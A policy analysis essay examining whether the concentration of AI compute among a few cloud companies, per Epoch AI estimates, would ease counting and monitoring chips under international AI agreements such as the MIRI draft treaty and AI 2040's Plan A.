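# Concentration of AI compute in a few cloud companies as a basis for verifying AI agreements

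## What an AI agreement would have to count, and why ownership matters

Training and running the most capable AI models takes very large numbers of specialized computer chips, and a small group of companies owns most of them. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle hold about 70% of the world's AI computing power, and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of what they use from cloud companies. This matters to people who study international agreements on AI, because an agreement to limit AI development would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Chips are harder to hide than code and data, which are easy to copy, because chips are housed in buildings, draw electricity and have buyers.

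Some proposals for such agreements include mandated consolidation, a treaty duty to move AI chips into a limited number of declared, monitored facilities. If a few companies have already gathered most of the chips into large data centers for commercial reasons, much of this consolidation may be done before any treaty exists.

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists who advise the United Nations, makes a general version of this argument. The board gives five reasons for building verification on computing power, or "compute": frontier AI requires it, large installations are detectable, suppliers can withhold it, inspectors can measure it, and few companies control it. The board concludes from the last reason that a verification system would need the consent of fewer players. Part of its evidence is that a single Taiwanese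 company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Concentrated manufacturing helps with tracking chips as they leave the factory, but knowing where they go afterwards, and who can account for them, depends on concentrated ownership, which needs its own evidence.

### AI chips and the scale of training

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is a processor built to do huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, the H100 cost about $34,000 when it was released in 2022, and a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load.

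To train a model, a developer runs it over a huge amount of data and adjusts its billions of internal numbers a little at a time. One chip would take far too long, so developers split the work among thousands of chips, which exchange results over fast connections. Frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute, the largest share, came from using more chips, with 33% from training for longer and 27% from better chips. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips.

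### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ too much in computing power for a headcount to mean much, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation works on numbers stored in eight binary digits, which are less precise than longer numbers but faster to process. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* added up all the main designs this way and found a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

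H100-equivalents measure peak speed, which chips rarely sustain, and leave out how fast a chip can fetch data from its memory and pass data to its neighbors. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* treats operations as only part of the comparison between Chinese and Western hardware. The omission matters most for inference, the running of a finished model. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposes an index that adds memory and communication between chips. Using that index, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A treaty that capped H100-equivalents could therefore still allow a large rise in what the permitted chips can do.

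Negotiators would also have to agree on the definition of the unit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead sets the unit at 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, about half the H100's 8-bit speed. For many chips the choice makes little difference, since halving the precision roughly doubles the speed of any chip designed for it. But a chip that performs 500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and has no 8-bit mode would count as about a quarter of an H100 by Epoch AI's method and about half by the treaty draft's, so inspectors using different definitions could report totals for the same warehouse that differ by a factor of two.

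### From chips to training runs

Chip counts matter to an agreement because they limit how much training anyone can do in a given time:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is always below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data.

Scher and colleagues calculate how long training runs would take on 16 H100s, the most that their draft would allow outside monitored facilities. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, so sixteen of them at 50% utilization perform about 1.58 × 10^16. At that rate, a run of 10^22 operations, the level at which the draft would require approval, takes about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore reach that level easily, but would need about two years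 to reach 10^24 operations, the level at which a training run would become illegal.

The same arithmetic gives the times for larger clusters. The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate for the training of xAI's Grok 4 model, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of when it made the estimate.

| Number of H100s | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 5 × 10^26 operations (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
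| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 58 days |

These times assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilization, and would double at 16 bits. They also assume that the chips work together efficiently, which gets harder when a cheater spreads them across many buildings.

### Counting chips and checking what they do

Stock verification means checking how many AI chips a country has and where they are, while use verification means checking what known chips are being used for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from researchers at RAND and elsewhere. They write that to show nobody is running a large undeclared project, verifiers must account for the work done in known data centers and rule out hidden data centers and large scattered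 collections of chips. By "large" they mean thousands of chips for several months. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide stock verification into tracking new chips from the factory and finding existing undeclared chips.

The tools are at very different stages of development. Inspectors could visit data centers and count chips almost immediately with current technology, according to MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on verification, if the host country lets them in. Checking how the chips are used is harder, because most chips that run AI models can also train them. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that record power use. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until research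 advances. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and espionage are available sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government that wanted to hide something.

Verifying how chips are used depends on verifying how many there are and where they are, since inspectors cannot monitor a chip they have not found. Ownership matters because owners have purchase records, and a government with authority over an owner can demand those records. If five companies own most of the chips, a government can begin its count by requesting records from those five.

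Besides an owner, a chip has an operator, a user whose work runs on it, and a location, which may be in another country. When OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, Epoch AI credits them to Microsoft, and its ownership figures do not show which country the chips are in. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate dataset for the compute that developers use. An inspector cannot determine where a chip is or what it is doing from the owner's name alone.

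### Breakout time and detection time

Finding a violation helps only if there is still time to do something about it. Breakout time is how long a state that breaks an agreement needs to gain a decisive advantage. Detection time is how long it takes the other parties to notice. They then need time to respond, for example by restarting their own AI programs. An agreement gives security only if

detection time + response time < breakout time

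Nuclear arms control worked on the same principle. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons then under negotiation with the Soviet Union. The assessment distinguished three problems: collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

Gan, an economist, models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. Because both countries keep installing chips during the pause, the same secret effort would take 8.6 months if it began after one year and 5.7 months if it began after two. Inspectors who need ten months to find a violation would have only two months to spare if it began on the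 first day, and would be too late if it began a year into the pause.

The exact figures deserve little weight. Gan takes the main inputs from a scenario rather than from measurements. Gan also assumes that being overtaken is itself decisive, even though in the same model a leader that waits out a three-year pause still reaches the most advanced stage first. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because more chips mean faster training.

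Concentration affects both sides of the inequality. Scher and colleagues point out that known, consolidated sites are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. They also concede that breakout may be too quick if AI chips are left in existence, whereas a country that had to rebuild after its chips and their supply chain were destroyed might need a decade or more. A state with large data centers already running could use them for forbidden training as soon as it decided to leave the agreement.

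### The claim in six premises

Six premises underlie the claim that commercial concentration already achieves much of what a treaty would. An agreement between rivals needs all six to be true, but a pact among close allies might not need the fourth.

1. A few firms hold most AI chips. The evidence for this is good. Epoch AI builds its estimates from company accounts, statements by chip sellers and analysts' reports, and gives ranges around them. A significant minority of chips belongs to other owners, for whom it has no full breakdown.

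2. This already supplies much of what mandated consolidation would. The premise is plausible for the largest sites, which Scher and colleagues would leave where they are and in private hands. Their draft also calls for registers, inspections and the relocation of smaller clusters, and it is open to dispute how far commercial practice can stand in for those.

3. The companies' governments can get accurate counts from them. Governments already rely on private firms for checks of other kinds: the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions airlines that verify passenger lists and banks that verify identities. Counting chips that a company owns looks feasible. Chips that it rents from others, or keeps abroad, may be harder to count.

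4. Other states can check those counts. This is perhaps the most contested premise. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Technology may not settle the matter soon, since the UN board reports that expert opinion on verification built into hardware runs from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

5. What lies outside is too small or too visible to matter. Scher and colleagues object that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. One percent of 15 million H100-equivalents is 150,000, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 39 days if someone could connect them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the size of a dangerous cluster shrinks.

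6. This will stay true for the life of an agreement. Proposed pauses last from a few years to several decades. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so today's chips will soon be a small part of the stock, and nobody can be sure who will own the rest. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year, which would make ever smaller clusters worth finding.

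## Who owns, operates, uses and houses AI chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. These companies, known as hyperscalers, run some of the world's largest data center businesses. Their combined share is the main evidence for the first premise, that a few firms hold most AI chips.

The figure is for owners. AI compute is less concentrated by user and by site than by owner, and the public evidence on users and sites is weaker.

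### What each company holds

Google has the largest share by a wide margin. Epoch AI attributes Google's lead to its self-designed TPUs, which make up about three quarters of Google's compute. The table's figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), which reported Epoch AI's data.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
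|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese buyers | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Others | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million | 100% |

The published split ends there because Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026, for which the data were not yet final. Its more recent sales figures suggest how quickly the ownership figures go out of date. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, or 40% of all the AI compute Google had owned nine months earlier.

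### Estimating ownership from sales

Companies do not publish lists of their AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from sales. It divides each chip designer's revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold, and supplements this with other public reports. It then allocates the world total among owners.

Some chips are easy to assign to owners. Google kept its TPUs and Amazon kept its Trainium chips until the end of 2025, so Epoch AI counts each company as the owner of all the chips it designed. It assigns Huawei's AI chips to Chinese buyers as a group because it found no evidence of large sales abroad. This method no longer works for TPUs in 2026, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of them directly from Broadcom.

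Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute and have many buyers, so their ownership is harder to estimate. Nvidia told investors that its five largest customers accounted for slightly over half of its data center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026, but it gave no figures for individual companies. For those figures, Epoch AI uses financial analysts, who estimate that Microsoft accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data center products brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue that year, and Microsoft presumably bought little else from Nvidia, so its share of data center revenue was roughly 21%.

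A share of revenue differs slightly from a share of chips, because hyperscalers pay an estimated 5–10% less than other buyers. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, they receive more chips per dollar than the average price would imply, by a factor of

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With *h* at one half, the factor lies between 1.03 and 1.06. Microsoft's 21% of the revenue therefore bought about 22% of the chips.

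Epoch AI then compares the shares with what the companies spent. If Meta's share had stayed at its 2024 level of 11%, Nvidia chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, even though Meta was investing heavily in AI that year. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised the share to about 13%. Such adjustments are reasonable, but they are based on judgment. The evidence for Oracle is even weaker, and the split of AMD's chips depends largely on one research firm's figures for 2024.

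Epoch AI estimated CoreWeave's chip count from its electrical capacity. CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. During 2025 it reported only its capacity, which reached 850 megawatts by the end of the year. Epoch AI divided the added power by what each type of chip needs, allowing for the rest of the server and the network, then added an estimate of chips awaiting installation to reach a figure of about 520,000. As a check, it calculated that the chips already running should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

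All of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each input from a plausible range, calculates the holdings, and repeats this thousands of times. The median result is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are its range. Epoch AI gives a range of 4.25 to 5.85 million H100-equivalents for Google and 1.87 to 2.84 million for Meta. If both were at the bottom of their ranges, and the missing chips belonged to companies outside the five, the five would still hold about 65% of the total, so the premise of concentration does not depend on the exact figure.

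### Why early reports gave lower shares

Simulated ranges do not account for bookkeeping mistakes, and the first version of the ownership data contained one. In April 2026, Epoch AI announced that the five companies controlled "about two-thirds" of the world's compute, and Network World reported "more than 60%". On April 15, Epoch AI corrected the data. It had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated that category and the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents.

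The five companies' holdings add up to about 14.3 million, which is 67% of the original total of 21.2 million and 71% of the corrected total of 20.2 million. The correction raised their share without changing what they owned, and the launch announcement, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), now gives it as over 70%. This share is easy to confuse with the five companies' share of Nvidia's chips, which is around 60%, and with their share of all AI compute at the start of 2024, which was 63%.

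This error matters for verification because it affected the count of chips with no named owner, where a hidden stockpile would also appear. For several days, the most detailed public estimate included a million H100-equivalents that did not exist. Inspectors relying on that estimate could have wrongly accused a state of hiding chips.

### The chips outside the five companies

The seven companies in the table together hold about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten use the same breakdown but call the units "chips". CoreWeave's 520,000 chips count as about 852,000 H100-equivalents because many of them are newer and faster than the H100. An inspector who read 852,000 as the number of chips would wrongly conclude that more than 300,000 were missing.

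China's share also depends on the unit. Chinese buyers own just over 5% of the total in H100-equivalents but around 11% in gigawatts, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses the same ownership data. This is probably because their chips do less computing per watt. China's share would therefore look larger under a treaty that set limits in megawatts than under one that set them in operations per second. Both figures cover Chinese companies as a group, and Epoch AI does not say which of them own the chips.

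The 3.36 million H100-equivalents under "Others" belong to several kinds of owner. Epoch AI believes that neoclouds such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda may hold most of the Nvidia chips in this category. The category also includes scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories, and firms that buy chips for their own use, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Nvidia attributed 15% of its data center revenue that year to "sovereign AI", its term for projects that governments outside the US support, though Epoch AI finds that companies own most of these projects. Chips later smuggled to China are probably also in this category, since most appear to have passed through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies.

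Most of these owners are not hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace many of the chips that Epoch AI has not assigned to a named company. Their rough guess is that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for.

The total excludes the AI chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, although Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own. It also excludes Nvidia's inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

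More importantly for an inspector, the total counts chips sold rather than chips running. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not start work until months later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. Inspectors who visited every data center in the world on the last day of 2025 would have missed between a fifth and two fifths of the stock, even if nobody had cheated. To find the rest, they would have needed to look in factories, warehouses and unfinished buildings.

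### Who uses the chips

OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic long relied on Amazon and Google, and in 2026 added CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use chips that belong to their parent companies, but they have to share them with the rest of the business. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

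| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that were probably in operation. Epoch AI had concluded in May that their combined share was probably under half. Much of the rest went to other cloud customers, smaller AI developers, and the systems that choose advertisements and posts for users of Google's and Meta's services. An agreement that monitored only the leading developers would miss more than half of the chips in operation, including many that could train large models.

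The user estimates are less reliable than the owner estimates, and their quality varies by developer. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this figure by assuming that the computing time OpenAI bought came from the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing, gives a similar result of 1.64 million chips.

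The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, its competitor, told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That would be roughly three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat the 1.4-gigawatt figure with caution.

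Estimating Google DeepMind's use involves more guesswork. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models account for about 35% of that half and 57% of the other half:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Applying this to the 3.42 million H100-equivalents that Google probably had running gives about 1.58 million. The range in the table is wide because Google has published neither percentage.

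Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide what counts as a developer's use of compute. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers. Epoch AI does not count those chips as OpenAI's, because OpenAI may be unable to move them to research. It does count similar arrangements for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for the computing. Including or excluding such chips can change a developer's total by 10–25%, so a treaty that limited how much compute one developer may use would need its own rule for counting them.

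### Where the chips are

Public knowledge of where AI chips are housed has improved quickly. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, around 15% of the global total at the time. By September 2026, the project covered 86 sites and 44% of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's latest estimate, for December 3, 2026, is 46% of deployed AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

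Koopmanschap and Barten still use the old figure of 15%. They pair it with the later total of 20.2 million, although Epoch AI calculated it from a total of about 15 million. They were right, however, that researchers could find more than 15%. The first version of the project looked only for very large facilities, and coverage has tripled since.

AI chips are far less concentrated by site than by owner. The five largest sites are Colossus 2 in Memphis, Stargate Abilene in Texas, New Carlisle in Indiana, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio and Microsoft's Fairwater in Atlanta. Epoch AI's latest estimates put their total at about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, which would be 24% of all the chips sold by the end of 2025 but a smaller share of today's larger stock. Epoch AI's database now covers 99 data centers, but one "data center" can be a group of buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart, so an inspector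 would have many more than 99 buildings to visit.

Researchers find these sites by searching news reports, building permits and satellite images. AI chips give off so much heat that most large facilities have rows of fans or cooling towers outside. Epoch AI counts and measures this equipment, estimates how much heat it can remove, and uses that to work out how much power the computers draw. Dividing by the power per chip gives the number of chips. The power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which is precise enough to establish that a site is large but not to show whether 20,000 chips have left it.

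When researchers do not know which chips a site contains, they infer the type from the ownership data. For instance, a Google data center that opened in early 2026 presumably has recent TPUs. Conversely, the ownership figure for xAI comes from estimates of its data centers. The ownership and data center datasets therefore share some errors, and agreement between them is weaker confirmation than if they were independent.

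Some kinds of site are probably missing. Many data centers under 100 megawatts attract little notice, but one just below that size could hold about 86,000 H100-equivalents at Stargate Abilene's density of about 864 per megawatt. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Coverage is also heavily American. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in the September version were Chinese, and attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building.

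Locating a data center does not always reveal who uses its chips, because cloud companies often keep their customers secret. At a Google data center in Omaha with about 199,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI is confident that Google owns the chips but marks Google DeepMind's use of them as speculative.

### Who could declare a shared cluster

Operators, the companies that run the machines day to day, are harder to count, and Epoch AI publishes no estimate of their shares. In most cases the owner is also the operator, but there can be several companies between the owner and the user. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. Epoch AI says CoreWeave's largest customer, which brought in 45% of its revenue in early 2026, was almost certainly Microsoft. If CoreWeave and Microsoft each reported all the chips they offer to customers, some chips would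 appear in both reports.

A harder case would be a cluster in which a different party fills each role. Suppose investors set up a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own a particular asset, and it buys 100,000 AI chips and leases them to a cloud company. The cloud company installs the chips in a property developer's building and rents the whole cluster to an AI lab.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips for Stargate Abilene, OpenAI uses them, and Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site. SpaceXAI shares ownership of Colossus 2 with outside investors, though Epoch AI attributes the whole site to SpaceXAI for simplicity. Meta's planned Hyperion data center will also have joint owners.

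None of the four parties in the imagined case could truthfully declare everything an inspector would want to know:

- The special purpose vehicle could produce invoices for 100,000 chips. It might have no staff at the site, and would then be relying on the cloud company's word that the chips were still there.
- The cloud company could say where the chips are, how many are working and which customer has them. But if the treaty asked for the chips it *owns*, it could truthfully answer "none".
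- The lab could describe its training runs, but it might not know which building they ran in.
- The property developer could report how much electricity the building uses, but probably not what the machines inside are doing.

A loosely worded duty to declare could therefore leave a cluster out of every register, if the vehicle and the cloud company each expected the other to declare it. It could also lead the vehicle, the cloud company and the lab to all declare the same cluster, so that 100,000 chips would be counted as 300,000.

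The cloud company is the best choice to make the main declaration, because it has daily access to the machines and would know if any of them moved. The vehicle's invoices and the lab's records could then serve as checks. This would mean placing the duty on operators and carefully defining "operator". The definition of ownership behind the 71% figure is too informal for this purpose, because Epoch AI uses it to describe who controls the compute and applies no strict legal or financial test. Under that definition the cluster would probably count as the cloud company's, even though the vehicle would hold legal title. If hyperscalers financed more of their chips through such vehicles, their share by legal title would fall even though they controlled as many chips as before.

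Declarations about users would also need frequent updating. The AI developer xAI built Colossus 1 and at first owned, operated and used it. In 2026 it agreed to rent the entire site, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, and Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user and SpaceXAI as the owner. No chips had to move, and an inspector who checked only ownership and location would not have detected the change of user.

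Chips can also move while the paperwork stays the same. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, allegedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia, and Epoch AI notes that the missing chips may have gone to China. Nvidia's sales records would have named the buyer correctly, but an inspector who used them to check Megaspeed's data centers would not have found the missing chips.

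## What mandated consolidation would add

Mandated consolidation would require companies to report when they move AI chips from one building to another, which they usually do not have to do now unless export controls apply. The second premise is that commercial concentration already provides much of what such a mandate would. We can test this by comparing current practice with the rules a treaty would impose.

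Two proposals are detailed enough to show what mandated consolidation would add. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in November 2025, would halt the development of more capable AI. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes "Plan A", under which the United States and China slow AI development together and audit each other's data centers.

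### The rules in the MIRI draft

The draft applies to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It also applies to clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s, so seven slow chips with 192 gigabytes each would count. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same jobs, so an owner could not escape the rule just by dividing a cluster between two rooms.

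Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into declared facilities. It would also have to submit a register of the chips' location, type, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice, wait for approval and allow inspectors to watch. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that owners couldn't write off chips and then secretly repair them.

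Under mandated consolidation, data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are and remain privately owned, provided that inspectors could secure and monitor them. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move their chips into larger facilities and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. The draft gives no general rule for clusters between the two sizes.

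The draft also forbids countries from spreading chips over more sites than inspectors can cover. It suggests, for example, that inspectors should be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. The hyperscalers' main data centers would probably need little relocation to meet these conditions. Universities, startups and companies with their own server rooms would have to do most of the moving.

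### How quickly inspectors could cover the chips

An appendix to the draft sets out a timetable that starts with the largest clusters, because they could reach forbidden levels of training soonest and are the easiest to find. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest by the second year.

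Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register most chips long before they register most clusters. They assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large items make up much of the total, as with personal wealth. They fitted the distribution to data that Pilz and colleagues had gathered on AI supercomputers. If the smallest cluster has 16 H100-equivalents, then

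share of clusters larger than *s* = (16 / *s*)^α

share of chips in those clusters = (16 / *s*)^(α − 1)

The exponent α must be greater than 1 for the second formula to work. The closer it is to 1, the more of the chips are in the largest clusters. Two illustrative values give very different timetables:

| Deadline | Clusters registered | Share of clusters (α = 1.1) | Share of chips (α = 1.1) | Share of chips (α = 1.5) |
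|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 | 0.08% | 53% | 4% |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 1% | 66% | 13% |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 13% | 83% | 40% |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Registering fewer than one cluster in a thousand would let authorities cover half the chips on the first day with the lower exponent, but almost none with the higher one.

The evidence on sites favors the lower exponent. The 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database hold nearly half of deployed AI compute, so large clusters must contain far more than 4% of the world's chips. Commercial construction has therefore already made a quick start possible. The distribution is less certain for small clusters, because the supercomputer data include few of them. Even with an exponent of 1.1, a sixth of the chips would remain unregistered after day 100, which at the end of 2025 would have been about 3.4 million H100-equivalents.

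The timetable also conflicts with the draft's articles, which give countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, whereas the appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100. The 120 days may be a legal deadline and the two years a forecast of how long enforcement would take, but read literally, the draft would put almost every country in breach after 120 days. A note to the article with the 120-day deadline suggests a third schedule, with ten days for clusters above 100,000 and 30 more for those above 10,000. These numbers are best treated as untested targets.

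"Day 1" also requires a lot of preparation. Scher and colleagues expect governments to have tracked clusters above 1,000, trained inspectors, and prepared buildings for relocated chips before the agreement takes effect. They acknowledge that a staged approach gives states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centers.

### Plan A and the 98.5% figure

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) summarizes the plan's rules for chips; its author, the blogger Scott Alexander, contributed some of the scenario's text. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them to licensed data centers called "whitesites", where each side's auditors could inspect the other's machines.

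Chip factories, buyers and data centers would all have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Any data center that trains AI would publish basic facts about its work, such as the size of its training runs, and would have to be able to prove that it was running the code it claimed. Eventually, either government would be able to halt the chips at any time.

Astral Codex Ten reports the scenario's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The US could then be confident that at least 98.5% of *China's* chips were in whitesites. The plan's supplement on covert projects gives a different estimate, an 80% chance that a competent Chinese effort, started a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the *world's* AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation.

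The 98.5% therefore seems to be what remains after subtracting roughly the top of that range. If so, it is cautious in one respect, because the authors think a smaller diversion is more likely. It also assumes that the US carries out the plan competently, and "no unambiguous evidence" includes cases in which American intelligence agencies have strong suspicions.

The change from the world's chips to China's matters more. At the end of 2025, a hidden 1.4% of the world total would have equaled about a quarter of Chinese buyers' recorded holdings, so "98.5% of China's chips" would have been far too high. The proportions could change by the time of a deal, and a covert project could also obtain chips from abroad. The remainder would also be large in absolute terms. The scenario assumes the world will have around 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 1.5% of that is 3 million,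 three fifths of what Google owned at the end of 2025.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* disputes the description of the plan as "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. The plan depends on declarations covering about 99% of the world's compute, and each government would have to trust the other's baseline figures, the inspectors and their equipment. This criticism applies equally to the MIRI draft. The percentage of chips found is only as accurate as the estimate of how many exist, and Epoch AI's April 2026 correction changed that estimate by a million.

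### What the companies already do, and what they do not

Commercial concentration helps most with finding chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably know where the large AI data centers are and could locate sites down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents. A treaty would also legally require owners of smaller sites to declare them, with sales records and interviews used to find those who did not.

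The companies' own purchase records are also a good starting point for counting chips. But the companies do not publish them, and nothing requires them to use the same units or the same definition of ownership. A shared register with serial numbers would remove much of the guesswork behind current estimates and make double counting easier to spot. Countries would have to update it constantly, because Broadcom alone ships TPUs so quickly that a register updated every 90 days could be millions of H100-equivalents out of date by the next update.

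A mandate would also cover the large share of chips not yet installed in data centers. The MIRI draft would have inspectors track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and would stop production at any factory they could not monitor. The hyperscalers' size does little to help track these chips, because the hyperscalers may not have received them yet.

The companies do much less to prevent unreported movement of chips. A hyperscaler has its own reasons to guard expensive equipment, but it chooses its sites for commercial advantage. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, observes that cloud companies go where power is cheap and incentives are generous, and that each new deployment abroad creates another route through which chips could be diverted.

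Large-scale smuggling occurred while ownership was already concentrated. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Investigators have documented only some of these routes in detail. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, enough to buy about 400 H100s at the launch price.

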